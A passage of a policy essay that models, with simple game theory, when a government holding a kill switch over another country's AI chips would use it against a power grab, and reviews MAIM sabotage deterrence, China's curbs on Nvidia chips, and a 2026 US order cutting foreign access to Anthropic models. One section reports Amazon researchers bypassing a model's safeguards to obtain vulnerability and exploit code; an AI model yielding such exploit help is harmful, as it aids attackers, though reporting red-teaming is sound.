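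In that case, though, the switch may also survive being used, as it might in the Emirates. If *r* is the chance that the switch survives a use, the holder gives up only (*s* − *r*) × *V* by acting. With *s* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.6, the holder in the example loses 10 + 18 = 28 points in total and gains 50, so it acts. The fear of wasting the switch matters most when the host is between the extremes and would leave the switch alone after a quiet takeover but could get rid of it after a shutdown.

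All this assumes that the holder knows a grab is happening. Let *p* be the chance that it is. A shutdown on a false alarm prevents nothing and uses up a switch that would have survived. Even if real plotters would certainly remove the switch, the holder in the example should act only when 50*p* exceeds 10 + 60 × (1 − *p*), or when it is more than about 64% sure. If the unused switch had no future value, the threshold would be 20%. A holder that wants to preserve the switch is therefore less likely to use it against a legitimate government on weak evidence. But plotters also have a reason to keep their intentions unclear until they have finished.

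### Making a shutdown more likely before a crisis

A holder can change some of these numbers in advance. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they mean a threat. They can tie their hands, by making the threat in public so that backing down would lose them support at home, or sink costs, by spending heavily beforehand on something such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war.

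Tying hands gives the holder another reason to act. If a leader would lose *A* by backing down, the holder acts when *q* × *H* + *A* exceeds *K* + *s* × *V*. In the example, any *A* above 20 is enough, even if the switch would certainly survive. Money already spent does not affect this comparison, because it is gone whatever the holder decides. It can only show the plotters that the holder cares, since a government with little at stake would not have spent it.

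Slantchev, another political scientist, objects that military moves do both at once, and the same is true of some preparations for a shutdown. A holder that moved its banks and hospitals off the host's AI services would pay for the move now, but a later shutdown would do it less harm. For American allies, such a move could matter more than any speech. Many of their firms depend on American cloud companies, so *K* might be far higher than 10.

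### What the plotters weigh

The plotters act on the credibility of the threat, *c*, which is the probability they assign to a shutdown. They do not need to know the holder's exact calculations. Let *G* be their gain, relative to the status quo, if the grab succeeds, *F* the penalty they suffer if it fails, and *D* the damage a shutdown does to them personally, whether the grab succeeds or fails. Assume that the grab succeeds unless a shutdown stops it.

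If no shutdown comes, they gain *G*. If one comes, they lose *D* and then face a gamble: with probability *q* they fail and lose *F*, and otherwise they still gain *G*. Their expected result is *G* − *c* × (*q* × (*G* + *F*) + *D*). They are better off not trying when this is negative, so the threat deters them when

*c* × (*q* × (*G* + *F*) + *D*) > *G*.

With *G* = 100, *F* = 100, *D* = 25 and *q* = 0.5, the bracket comes to 125, so the plotters must believe the chance of a shutdown is above 0.8. If a shutdown would stop the grab nine times in ten (*q* = 0.9), the bracket comes to 205 and a chance of about 0.49 is enough. The table shows the credibility needed for other values, with *G* and *D* unchanged.

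| Penalty for a failed grab | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = 100 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| *F* = 50 | None suffices | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| *F* = 0 | None suffices | None suffices | 0.87 |

Where no figure is enough to deter the plotters, they should go ahead even if they are certain of a shutdown. For example, with *F* = 0 and *q* = 0.5, they would still be 25 points better off on average, because failure only returns them to where they started, apart from the damage *D*.

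The penalty for a failed attempt to seize power comes mostly from inside the host country, because a foreign government can stop the machines but cannot imprison the plotters. The switch will therefore deter best where courts and soldiers still punish failed attempts, and worst where the plotters already control the prosecutors or expect to go to prison even if they do nothing.

Zagare would say that the threat in the "none suffices" cases lacks capability. He calls a threat capable only if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than if it had never acted. In his theory, deterrence always fails without capability, but credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient. He shows this with a game in which a challenger may make a demand, the defender may concede or resist, and a challenger that meets resistance must back down or fight. A challenger that would rather fight than accept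 the status quo makes its demand even if it fully believes the defender's threat. A challenger that would back down at the first resistance makes no demand, even if the defender would never choose to fight. Some plotters would probably also give up once a few judges and generals objected, so no foreign government would need to threaten them.

A credibility of 0.8 against determined plotters is hard to achieve, because the holder must notice the grab, judge it illegitimate and dare to act. If these steps were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 93% to give 0.8 overall, or about 79% to give 0.49. A more reliable shutdown also makes the holder more willing to act. In the holder's example, a shutdown at *q* = 0.9 prevents 90 points of harm against a loss of at most 70, so the holder acts whether or not the switch would survive. Making the lock harder to break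 may therefore deter plotters more than any declaration would.

### Stopping a grab that has already begun

Schelling notes that once a threat has failed to deter, it has lost its purpose and both sides would like a way out of it. This is true of pure punishment, but a shutdown may also stop the grab, and that benefit remains after deterrence has failed. When *F* = 0 and *q* = 0.5, no threat deters the plotters, but a holder with the values used earlier would still act if *s* were below two-thirds, and would defeat half the grabs it opposed.

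Conversely, suppose a shutdown would hurt the plotters badly but could not stop them, because the decisive part of the plan needs no AI. Then *q* = 0, and the holder would incur *K* and lose the switch without preventing anything. It would have no reason to act, so the plotters need not fear a shutdown, however large *D* is.

A switch that deters well may look weak when the holder uses it. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) argues that classical deterrence theory overlooks how states select themselves into disputes. Plotters would also select themselves. Suppose half of them have stockpiled unlocked chips, so a shutdown would stop them only 30% of the time, compared with 90% for the rest. If both groups put the chance of a shutdown at 0.6, the unprepared give up and the prepared go ahead. The holder then faces only prepared plotters, and seven in ten shutdowns fail, even though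 the switch has deterred half of the plotters. The holder will also be more reluctant to use the switch, because a shutdown against prepared plotters prevents only 30 points of harm. It will act only if *s* is below one-third.

### Where the inequalities mislead

A grab usually needs many people, and *G*, the gain from success, differs among them. A general's driver or a data-centre engineer may face the same prison sentence as the leader but gain much less from success. With *G* = 20, *F* = 100, *D* = 25 and *q* = 0.5, a credibility of 0.24 is enough to deter them. The threat could therefore deter the followers even when it does not deter the leader, unless AI systems have taken over the followers' jobs.

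The sums also assume that the grab is certain to succeed if the holder does nothing. If it might fail anyway, the plotters have less to gain from trying, and a weaker threat can deter them. But the holder also has less reason to use up its switch, and may wait too long for the host's own courts and generals to act.

*H* measures only harm to the holder, and the people living under the usurper may suffer far more. A usurper can therefore lower *H* by offering the holder a trade agreement or a military guarantee, without treating those people any better. If such offers cut *H* to 20, the shutdown in the example would prevent only 10 points of harm, no more than the holder would lose by acting, so the holder would have no reason to act even if it were about to lose the switch. This seems a serious weakness of a foreign check on power, because the plotters can bargain with the government that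 holds it.

Finally, plotters can misjudge *c* and *q*. Those convinced that history is on their side may put the chance of a shutdown near zero, whatever the holder has said. Some plotters don't weigh the odds, so the inequality doesn't describe what would deter them.

### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

The best-known proposal for deterrence through threats to AI systems concerns rival states rather than usurpers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to act against a rival that is building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They propose that the United States and China turn this into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each threatens to sabotage any project of the other's that seems about to give it lasting dominance. The threats escalate from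 covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which are similar to the foreign kill switch.

The "use it or lose it" argument applies even more strongly to MAIM. A secret way into a rival's network can often be used only once too, because the rival closes it after an attack. If the rival would soon be too powerful to sabotage, *s* is close to zero and *H* is very large. The threat is then quite believable, but each side also has a strong reason to strike early, even on poor evidence.

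*Refining MAIM*, an essay in a series by individual authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Its main objection concerns red lines, the acts that are supposed to trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as one. But a state can approach that point in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, and a foreign government may not see them at all. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

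Its other main objection is that sabotage delays a project without stopping it. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A state that expects to dominate the world has a very large *G*, so a low *q* will not deter it. The sabotaging state would have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project, which would raise the risk of war.

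A kill switch would probably be a more believable threat than sabotage, if the locks hold. It could stop every locked chip, even hidden ones that no cyberattack or missile could reach. Some power grabs also cross a visible line, such as the arrest of a parliament, although careful plotters would avoid one. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the victim of covert sabotage may not know who did it. With a kill switch, everyone would know which governments had refused to sign a licence. But a host has to accept the locks beforehand, and sabotage needs no such permission.

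Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND doubt, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state from pursuing an AI project. The state loses the project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so the threat gives it no reason to stop. In the plotters' inequality, *F* and *D* are then both zero, and the condition becomes *c* × *q* × *G* > *G*, which can never hold because neither probability can exceed one. The objection is much weaker against a foreign kill switch, because a general who tries to seize power and fails may spend the rest of his life in prison.

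Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival continues despite the threat. The rival must spend money on protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research, and it reveals its aims by ignoring the warnings. They also say that sabotage is pre-emptive, so it does not depend on identifying an attacker or retaliating. These are good arguments for using sabotage to slow a rival down, but they mostly concern a rival whom the threat has failed to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja do maintain that no state would keep racing regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response.

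They also disagree that red lines must be precise. American generals have suggested, without defining a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter, since America's rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The example also applies poorly to a single-use switch. On the MAIM ladder, a state can answer a doubtful case with a small act of sabotage to show where the line is. A holder that can use its switch only once cannot give that kind of warning, so it has more need to say in advance what would provoke it.

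MAIM's credibility also depends on the states involved. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for MAIM into a chain of premises and gives only about 70% probability to the first, which depends on Chinese leaders taking the danger of a decisive American advantage seriously. A foreign kill switch depends on a similar premise, that the holder's leaders will recognise an AI-assisted power grab in another country as a threat to their own.

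Mueller has since helped develop an alternative to threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. For the United States, that could mean spare chips, scattered data centres and domestic suppliers. The same measures would lower *q* for a foreign holder of a kill switch and help an American usurper survive a shutdown. If Washington stockpiled unlocked chips, its allies would find it hard to tell whether it feared Chinese sabotage or was preparing to manage without needing their consent.

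## Why would a holder keep waiting, and what does waiting cost?

The value of an unused switch depends on what the holder might need it for later and whether it will still work then. The same is true of cyber weapons, which stop working once the target repairs the software flaw they rely on. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple model of when to use such a weapon, and much of it applies to a kill switch.

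### The timing model

The model divides time into rounds, such as years, and uses three terms:

- *Stakes* are what the attacker would gain by using the weapon in the current round. It knows today's stakes, but only the odds of future ones.
- *Persistence* is the chance that a weapon left unused will still work in the next round.
- *Stealth* is the chance that a weapon will still work in the next round after the attacker has used it.

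The term "stealth" comes from cyber attacks, which can be used again if nobody notices them. Everyone would notice a shutdown, so for a kill switch "stealth" means only the chance that the host keeps the locked chips afterwards, and that chance is zero if the switch is strictly single-use.

The holder's patience also matters. If its patience is 0.9, a gain of one point next year is worth 0.9 points today. The holder picks a threshold and uses the switch the first time the stakes reach it. The holder may waste the switch on a minor case if the threshold is low, or lose the switch before a serious case arrives if the threshold is high.

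Let *t* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given round, *m* the average stakes when they do, and *d* persistence multiplied by patience. In each round the holder either acts and gains *m*, or keeps a switch that is worth *d* × *V* to it. For a single-use switch, the formula of Axelrod and Iliev then reduces to

*V* = *t* × *m* / (1 − (1 − *t*) × *d*).

Suppose that there is one power grab every year and that its stakes are a whole number from 1 to 6, all equally likely. A holder that acts only when the stakes are 5 or more has *t* = 1/3 and *m* = 5.5. The table gives the value of the switch at each threshold for three values of *d*.

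| The holder acts at | *d* = 0.98 | *d* = 0.81 | *d* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 5.45 | 3.08 | 1.60 |
| 5 or more | 5.29 | 3.99 | 2.62 |
| 4 or more | 4.90 | 4.20 | 3.23 |
| 3 or more | 4.46 | 4.11 | 3.53 |
| 2 or more | 3.98 | 3.85 | 3.60 |
| any stakes | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

At *d* = 0.98, the holder does best by waiting for a 6. At 0.81 (90% persistence and a patience of 0.9), it should act on a 4 or higher. At 0.45, it should act on a 2 or higher, because it will probably lose the switch soon anyway. A holder will therefore wait longest to use the most durable switch.

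A holder has less reason to wait if the switch can survive being used. In an example with 80% persistence, Axelrod and Iliev find that raising stealth from 10% to 80% nearly triples the weapon's value and lowers the best threshold for using it from 3 to 1.

Rare disasters, by contrast, give the holder more reason to wait. If the six faces of the die stand for stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the holder with *d* = 0.81 should wait for one of the top two faces instead of the top three. The stakes of power grabs are probably closer to this pattern, since most leaders who overstep their powers do limited damage and a few end up ruling for life.

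Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over Japan's detention of a trawler captain. China then controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, and buyers had been content to depend on it. Japan released the captain within three days, but the buyers began investing in other sources. They judge that China acted too early, because it could have kept this power for years and used it when more was at stake, though they add that second-guessing a government's choice is always problematic.

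### Can a holder wait too long?

Because a kill switch is public, most of its benefit should come from deterring plots, whereas a secret cyber weapon deters nobody and benefits its owner only when used. The model leaves out deterrence and treats the stakes as random, although plotters can choose how much power to seize.

A holder that waits for a 6 will see, on average, five smaller grabs first. Their stakes average 3, so the holder lets 15 points of harm pass in order to prevent 6. This is sensible in the model, because a single-use switch could have stopped only one of those grabs anyway. But if the plotters know the threshold, they will stop at 5. The switch still deters the worst grabs, but it leaves plotters free to attempt all the others, perhaps several in a row.

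A holder that announced a threshold of 2 could deter nearly everything if plotters believed it. But if somebody tests the announcement with a 3, keeping the switch is worth more to a patient holder than using it, and plotters can work this out too. Because there is always some worse case to save the switch for, a holder that reasons this way every time will never use it. Once plotters realise this, the switch deters nobody.

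Plotters also learn about the holder's threshold from each grab it lets pass. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that the holder acts when the stakes are 4 or more, a 30% chance that it acts only at 6 or more, and a 30% chance that it never acts. If a grab with stakes of 5 then goes unpunished, they can rule out a threshold of 4, and the other two possibilities rise to 50% each. Their estimate of the chance of a shutdown falls from 40% to zero for another grab with stakes of 5, and from 70% to 50% for one with stakes of 6.

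Observers can't tell from a holder's restraint whether it is patient, is afraid of the consequences of using the switch, or has found out that the switch doesn't work. The holder can say it is saving the switch for something worse, but a holder that was afraid or had a broken switch would say the same.

The holder could demonstrate the switch by stopping one data centre for an hour. Everyone would then know that the lock works, but the host would have a strong reason to start replacing its chips. Suppose the demonstration cuts the switch's chance of surviving each year from 90% to 50%. An unused switch would then last two years on average instead of ten, so the holder would have a more believable threat for a much shorter time. The host's engineers could also study how the chips behaved during the outage.

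The holder could instead test identical chips on its own territory with foreign observers present. This would cause less alarm and show that the design works, but not that the holder is willing to stop a friendly country's hospitals and banks, which plotters are more likely to doubt.

### One use and many hosts

A chip supplier may hold switches over dozens of countries. If each switch works only once, the supplier faces each country's plotters a single time, but later plotters can watch what happens to earlier ones. Game theorists call this the chain-store game.

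In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), the economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain with shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. An early war looks sensible because it might deter later rivals. But in the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain will share the market. The rival in the nineteenth town knows that a war there would not change what happens in the twentieth, so he need not fear one either. The same reasoning works back to the first town, so the chain never fights. Selten found the logic sound but said that in the chain's place he would fight anyway.

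David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) that the result changes if the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early, because sharing the market once would prove that it is ordinary.

Suppose plotters in 20 host countries decide in turn whether to attempt a power grab, and go ahead only if they put the chance of a shutdown below one half. Suppose also that they start with a 1% suspicion that the holder will punish every power grab, however much doing so hurts the holder itself. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the plotters in the first 14 countries do nothing, because even an ordinary holder would act against them to protect its reputation. A plot becomes worth the risk only when six hosts are left.

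This would be better news for holders if a shutdown in one country didn't give every other host a reason to remove its locks, just as a price war in one town leaves a chain able to fight in the next. For the holder with *d* = 0.81, the switch over each host is worth 4.2 points. If one shutdown cuts persistence everywhere else from 90% to 50%, the value of each remaining switch falls to 3.6 points. With five other hosts, the holder loses 3 points on top of the 3.4 that keeping the first switch was worth, so it would hold back even at stakes of 6. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the holder would later use each of the other switches without worrying about the rest.

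A shutdown can make the holder's other switches stronger or weaker, depending mainly on how easily the other hosts can replace their chips. If they have no other supplier, their plotters learn that the holder is serious, and their governments can do little about it. If they can buy chips elsewhere, many will do so, which weakens the holder's remaining switches.

Other governments' reactions would also depend on why the holder used the switch. An elected government might not mind if the holder shut down a neighbouring country's compute after the arrest of that country's parliament, and might even welcome the protection. But if the holder did this to a country during a quarrel over tariffs, every government that trades with the holder would have to expect the same.

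### Leaving the cost to another holder

Several governments sharing a switch have a further reason to wait, since each would rather let another take the blame for using it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone in a group benefits if one member acts, but only that member bears the burden.

Suppose that any holder can stop the chips alone by refusing to sign, that stopping a grab is worth 50 points to each holder, and that a holder who refuses loses 10 points to the host's retaliation. A single holder would certainly refuse. If there are two, and both reason the same way, the chance that neither refuses is 4%. With nine holders it rises to 16%, because each counts on the other eight and has only an 18% chance of refusing. Adding holders therefore makes the switch less reliable here, whereas it would make the switch more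 reliable if refusals were independent events with a fixed probability.

The problem is worse if six of nine signatures are enough for a licence, because four governments must then refuse in order to block it. The first to announce its refusal risks retaliation without knowing whether three others will follow. The holders could agree in advance to refuse together and to compensate whichever of them suffers most. Without such an agreement, the plotters may see little difference between a long consultation among allies and permission.

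### China and the H20

So far we have assumed that the switch loses persistence at a fixed rate while the holder waits. In practice the rate depends on the host, which may start replacing its chips if it becomes suspicious.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator wanted explanations and documents about possible security risks. It noted that American lawmakers were calling for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had disclosed that Nvidia's "remote shutdown" technology was mature.

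Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) identifies American proposals for location checks as the regulator's main reason for stepping in. Those proposals concerned tracking, but a government that lets someone else track its chips may reasonably wonder what else could be done to the chips. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned of foreign chips with hidden remote controls and suggested Chinese-designed ones for sensitive posts.

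Nvidia denied the charge the same evening, and again at length in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company compares a chip with a built-in switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia warns that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

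Much of this argument concerns secret switches, and a host could agree to a lock openly and inspect the design. But the point about trust applies to open switches too, and China's conduct supports it. A company's denial would not settle whether a secret switch exists, because a company under American law would probably have to deny the switch if it had one.

Chinese policy became stricter over the following months. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August the authorities had sent notices discouraging firms from using the H20, most strongly for government and security work. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reported that in November officials told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30% complete had to remove installed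 foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

When Washington approved the much more powerful H200 in January 2026, Chinese officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary and gave no reason, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Later that month, Nvidia's Colette Kress said the company had stopped sending licensed chips of that generation to China but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

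Fear of a shutdown was only one possible motive for China's restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chips. China also wants customers for Huawei and its other chipmakers, and in January it considered requiring H200 buyers to purchase a quota of Chinese chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Asia Financial that Beijing was also seeking concessions before President Trump's visit in April.

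The best sign that security mattered is that the strictest rules applied to the state and critical infrastructure. Early in January, The Decoder reported that China was expected to let private firms buy the H200 for commercial use while keeping it from the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure. If China had only wanted to help Huawei, it would have had less reason to draw the line there. But those users also have to worry about spying and losing their supply, so this pattern doesn't show that China feared a kill switch in particular.

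China's caution is expensive. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. China can bear the expense partly because it has its own chipmaker, Huawei. A country without one would find it harder to act on the same suspicion.

### The rumour about the F-35

Buyers of the F-35, an American stealth fighter, had a similar scare in March 2025. German security experts worried that Washington could disable the German air force's jets in a dispute, according to EurAsian Times' *NO “Kill Switch” In F-35!*. The Pentagon and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, denied that the jet had a kill switch.

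Several governments were reconsidering the jet at the time, most of them for other reasons. According to OPB's *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe* (2025), Portugal's defence minister cited the American stance in NATO when he questioned replacing 28 older fighters with F-35s, and Canada's new prime minister, Mark Carney, ordered a review of a plan to buy 88. Trump had repeatedly suggested that Canada should become an American state, which would give any Canadian government reason to reconsider the purchase.

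In August 2025 Spain ruled out the F-35 in favour of a European fighter. *America’s F-35 is stealthy in combat but lights up the radar* (Ma, 2025) reports that Swiss lawmakers wanted to cancel a $9.1 billion order, but this followed a 39% American tariff on Swiss goods. In Germany, a labour representative at Airbus called on Berlin to cancel its order, but Airbus builds competing aircraft, so his members would have gained from a cancellation whether or not the F-35 had a kill switch.

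Other buyers were not put off. The Netherlands and Norway voiced support for the programme, according to Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025). Zona Militar reported that Belgium and Switzerland dismissed the rumour and said they could operate the jets independently.

Spain's decision was therefore the clearest change in purchasing during those months, and nothing ties it to the rumour. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* attributes the allies' unease mainly to political and economic uncertainty, and describes the rumour as cover for governments that wanted to voice their doubts. It also mentions a more ordinary worry, that Washington controls the fleet's upkeep, so an air force that depends on American spare parts and software is vulnerable even without a hidden switch.

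The F-35 is weaker evidence for hedging than the H20. On its own, the rumour of a kill switch seems to have changed few buyers' plans, perhaps because a fighter order takes years to replace and the buyers were American allies. But it gave governments that already distrusted Washington another argument for leaving, and a real kill switch would give them a much stronger one.

A host that hedges against a shutdown by slowly replacing its locked chips gives the holder a reason to act earlier and over a smaller offence. In the die example, with patience at 0.9, the best threshold drops from 4 to 3 when persistence falls from 90% to 80%, and to 2 when persistence falls to 50%.

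## What happened when access to American technology was cut off?

No government is known to have shut down another country's AI chips, so the nearest evidence comes from cut-offs of other American technology. The largest was in June 2026, when the US government barred every foreigner, including citizens of its closest allies, from two of the world's most capable AI models.

### The order of 12 June 2026

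The American company Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software against hackers.

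At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to provide two of its models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models online.

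Allied governments had spent months securing access to Mythos for their departments, banks and companies, and they lost it overnight, according to The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models*. Washington made no exception for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries an earlier version, Mythos Preview. The order named only the two new models, so some of those institutions may have kept the old one. Parts of the United States' own National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, also lost Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people quoted in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

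Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to Freifeld's Reuters report on the letter. The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw.

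The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said testers at the Commerce Department had since judged both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own testers gave its order little support.

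Outsiders had reason to suspect another motive. Earlier in the year the government had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026). Allies therefore had to guess whether they had lost access because of a security problem or because of a quarrel between Washington and Anthropic.

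### The legal basis and the reversal

The letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and on a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

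Neither fits well. The regulation covers a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but the order applied to every foreigner in the world. It is also doubtful that someone abroad who types a question into an American model has received an export. Commerce treated remote use of software as not an export in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, and the pending Remote Access Security Act would hardly be necessary if the department already had this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The weak legal basis did not slow the cut-off, because Anthropic complied with the order before arguing about it.

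On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that European officials and other allies were still waiting and said they were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. It also reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, so being based in an allied country was evidently not enough to make a company trusted.

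Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced this, it was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

Anthropic had made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised officials earlier access to new models for testing, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. By September Lutnick was satisfied that the company had "done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

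### How this differs from a kill switch over chips

The order withdrew two models but did not shut off any chips. Foreign users had no machines to seize or unlock, because the models' weights stayed on servers those users did not control. The order named no target country and was not meant to stop a power grab. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so few ministries or hospitals could have come to depend on it. A country that lost all its AI compute would lose systems it had used for years and have no older model to fall back on.

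Commerce wanted to cut off foreigners but could not separate them from Americans, which raised *K*, the holder's loss from acting. Chip locks would have the same problem. A lock can target a particular data centre, but that data centre may serve customers in fifty countries. If American allies shut down American compute, they would cut off their own banks and ministries, much as Commerce cut off the NSA.

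Washington imposed a very broad cut-off, although an analyst quoted by Resilience Media before the order had doubted that it would ever use a full kill switch. The analyst thought that doing so would damage trust in American providers, and that they would lobby hard against it. Within two days of the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The holder of a kill switch may struggle to sustain a shutdown that hurts its own industry.

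The order made Washington's threat against American AI companies stronger. Kessler told Congress that companies that refuse to cooperate now know his bureau can restrict their products, according to S&P Global. On the day Mythos partially returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few partners at the government's request. A kill switch can be used more than once against a company that cannot leave, and Anthropic could not move out of American jurisdiction in two weeks. It had also filed to sell shares to the public, and the risk of the government turning off its models again could have spoiled the sale, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

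The American government does not want others to be able to switch off the AI it relies on itself. A week before the order, it issued a national security memorandum requiring officials to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" AI systems on which American forces depend. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that the government then made Anthropic do this to America's allies. The memorandum does not mention allies as possible holders of a kill switch, but it makes Washington seem less likely to accept MacAskill's plan to give switches to eight of them.

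### What allies said, and what they did

The first reactions were angry. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* collected similar statements from politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, who called access to the best models critical infrastructure. Such statements are easy to make, and a candidate for office benefits from them.

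When G7 leaders met in France that month, some reportedly discussed a channel through which vetted allies and firms could regain access. EU officials later made a similar request, according to Chavez's *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026). Chavez concludes that these governments wanted access to American technology rather than an exit from it, and he proposes that the United States bind itself to rules on future cut-offs. The EU had already been negotiating for more American AI. Shortly before the order, it said that Anthropic had offered it Mythos, and OpenAI had decided to give its own cybersecurity model to the European Commission, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

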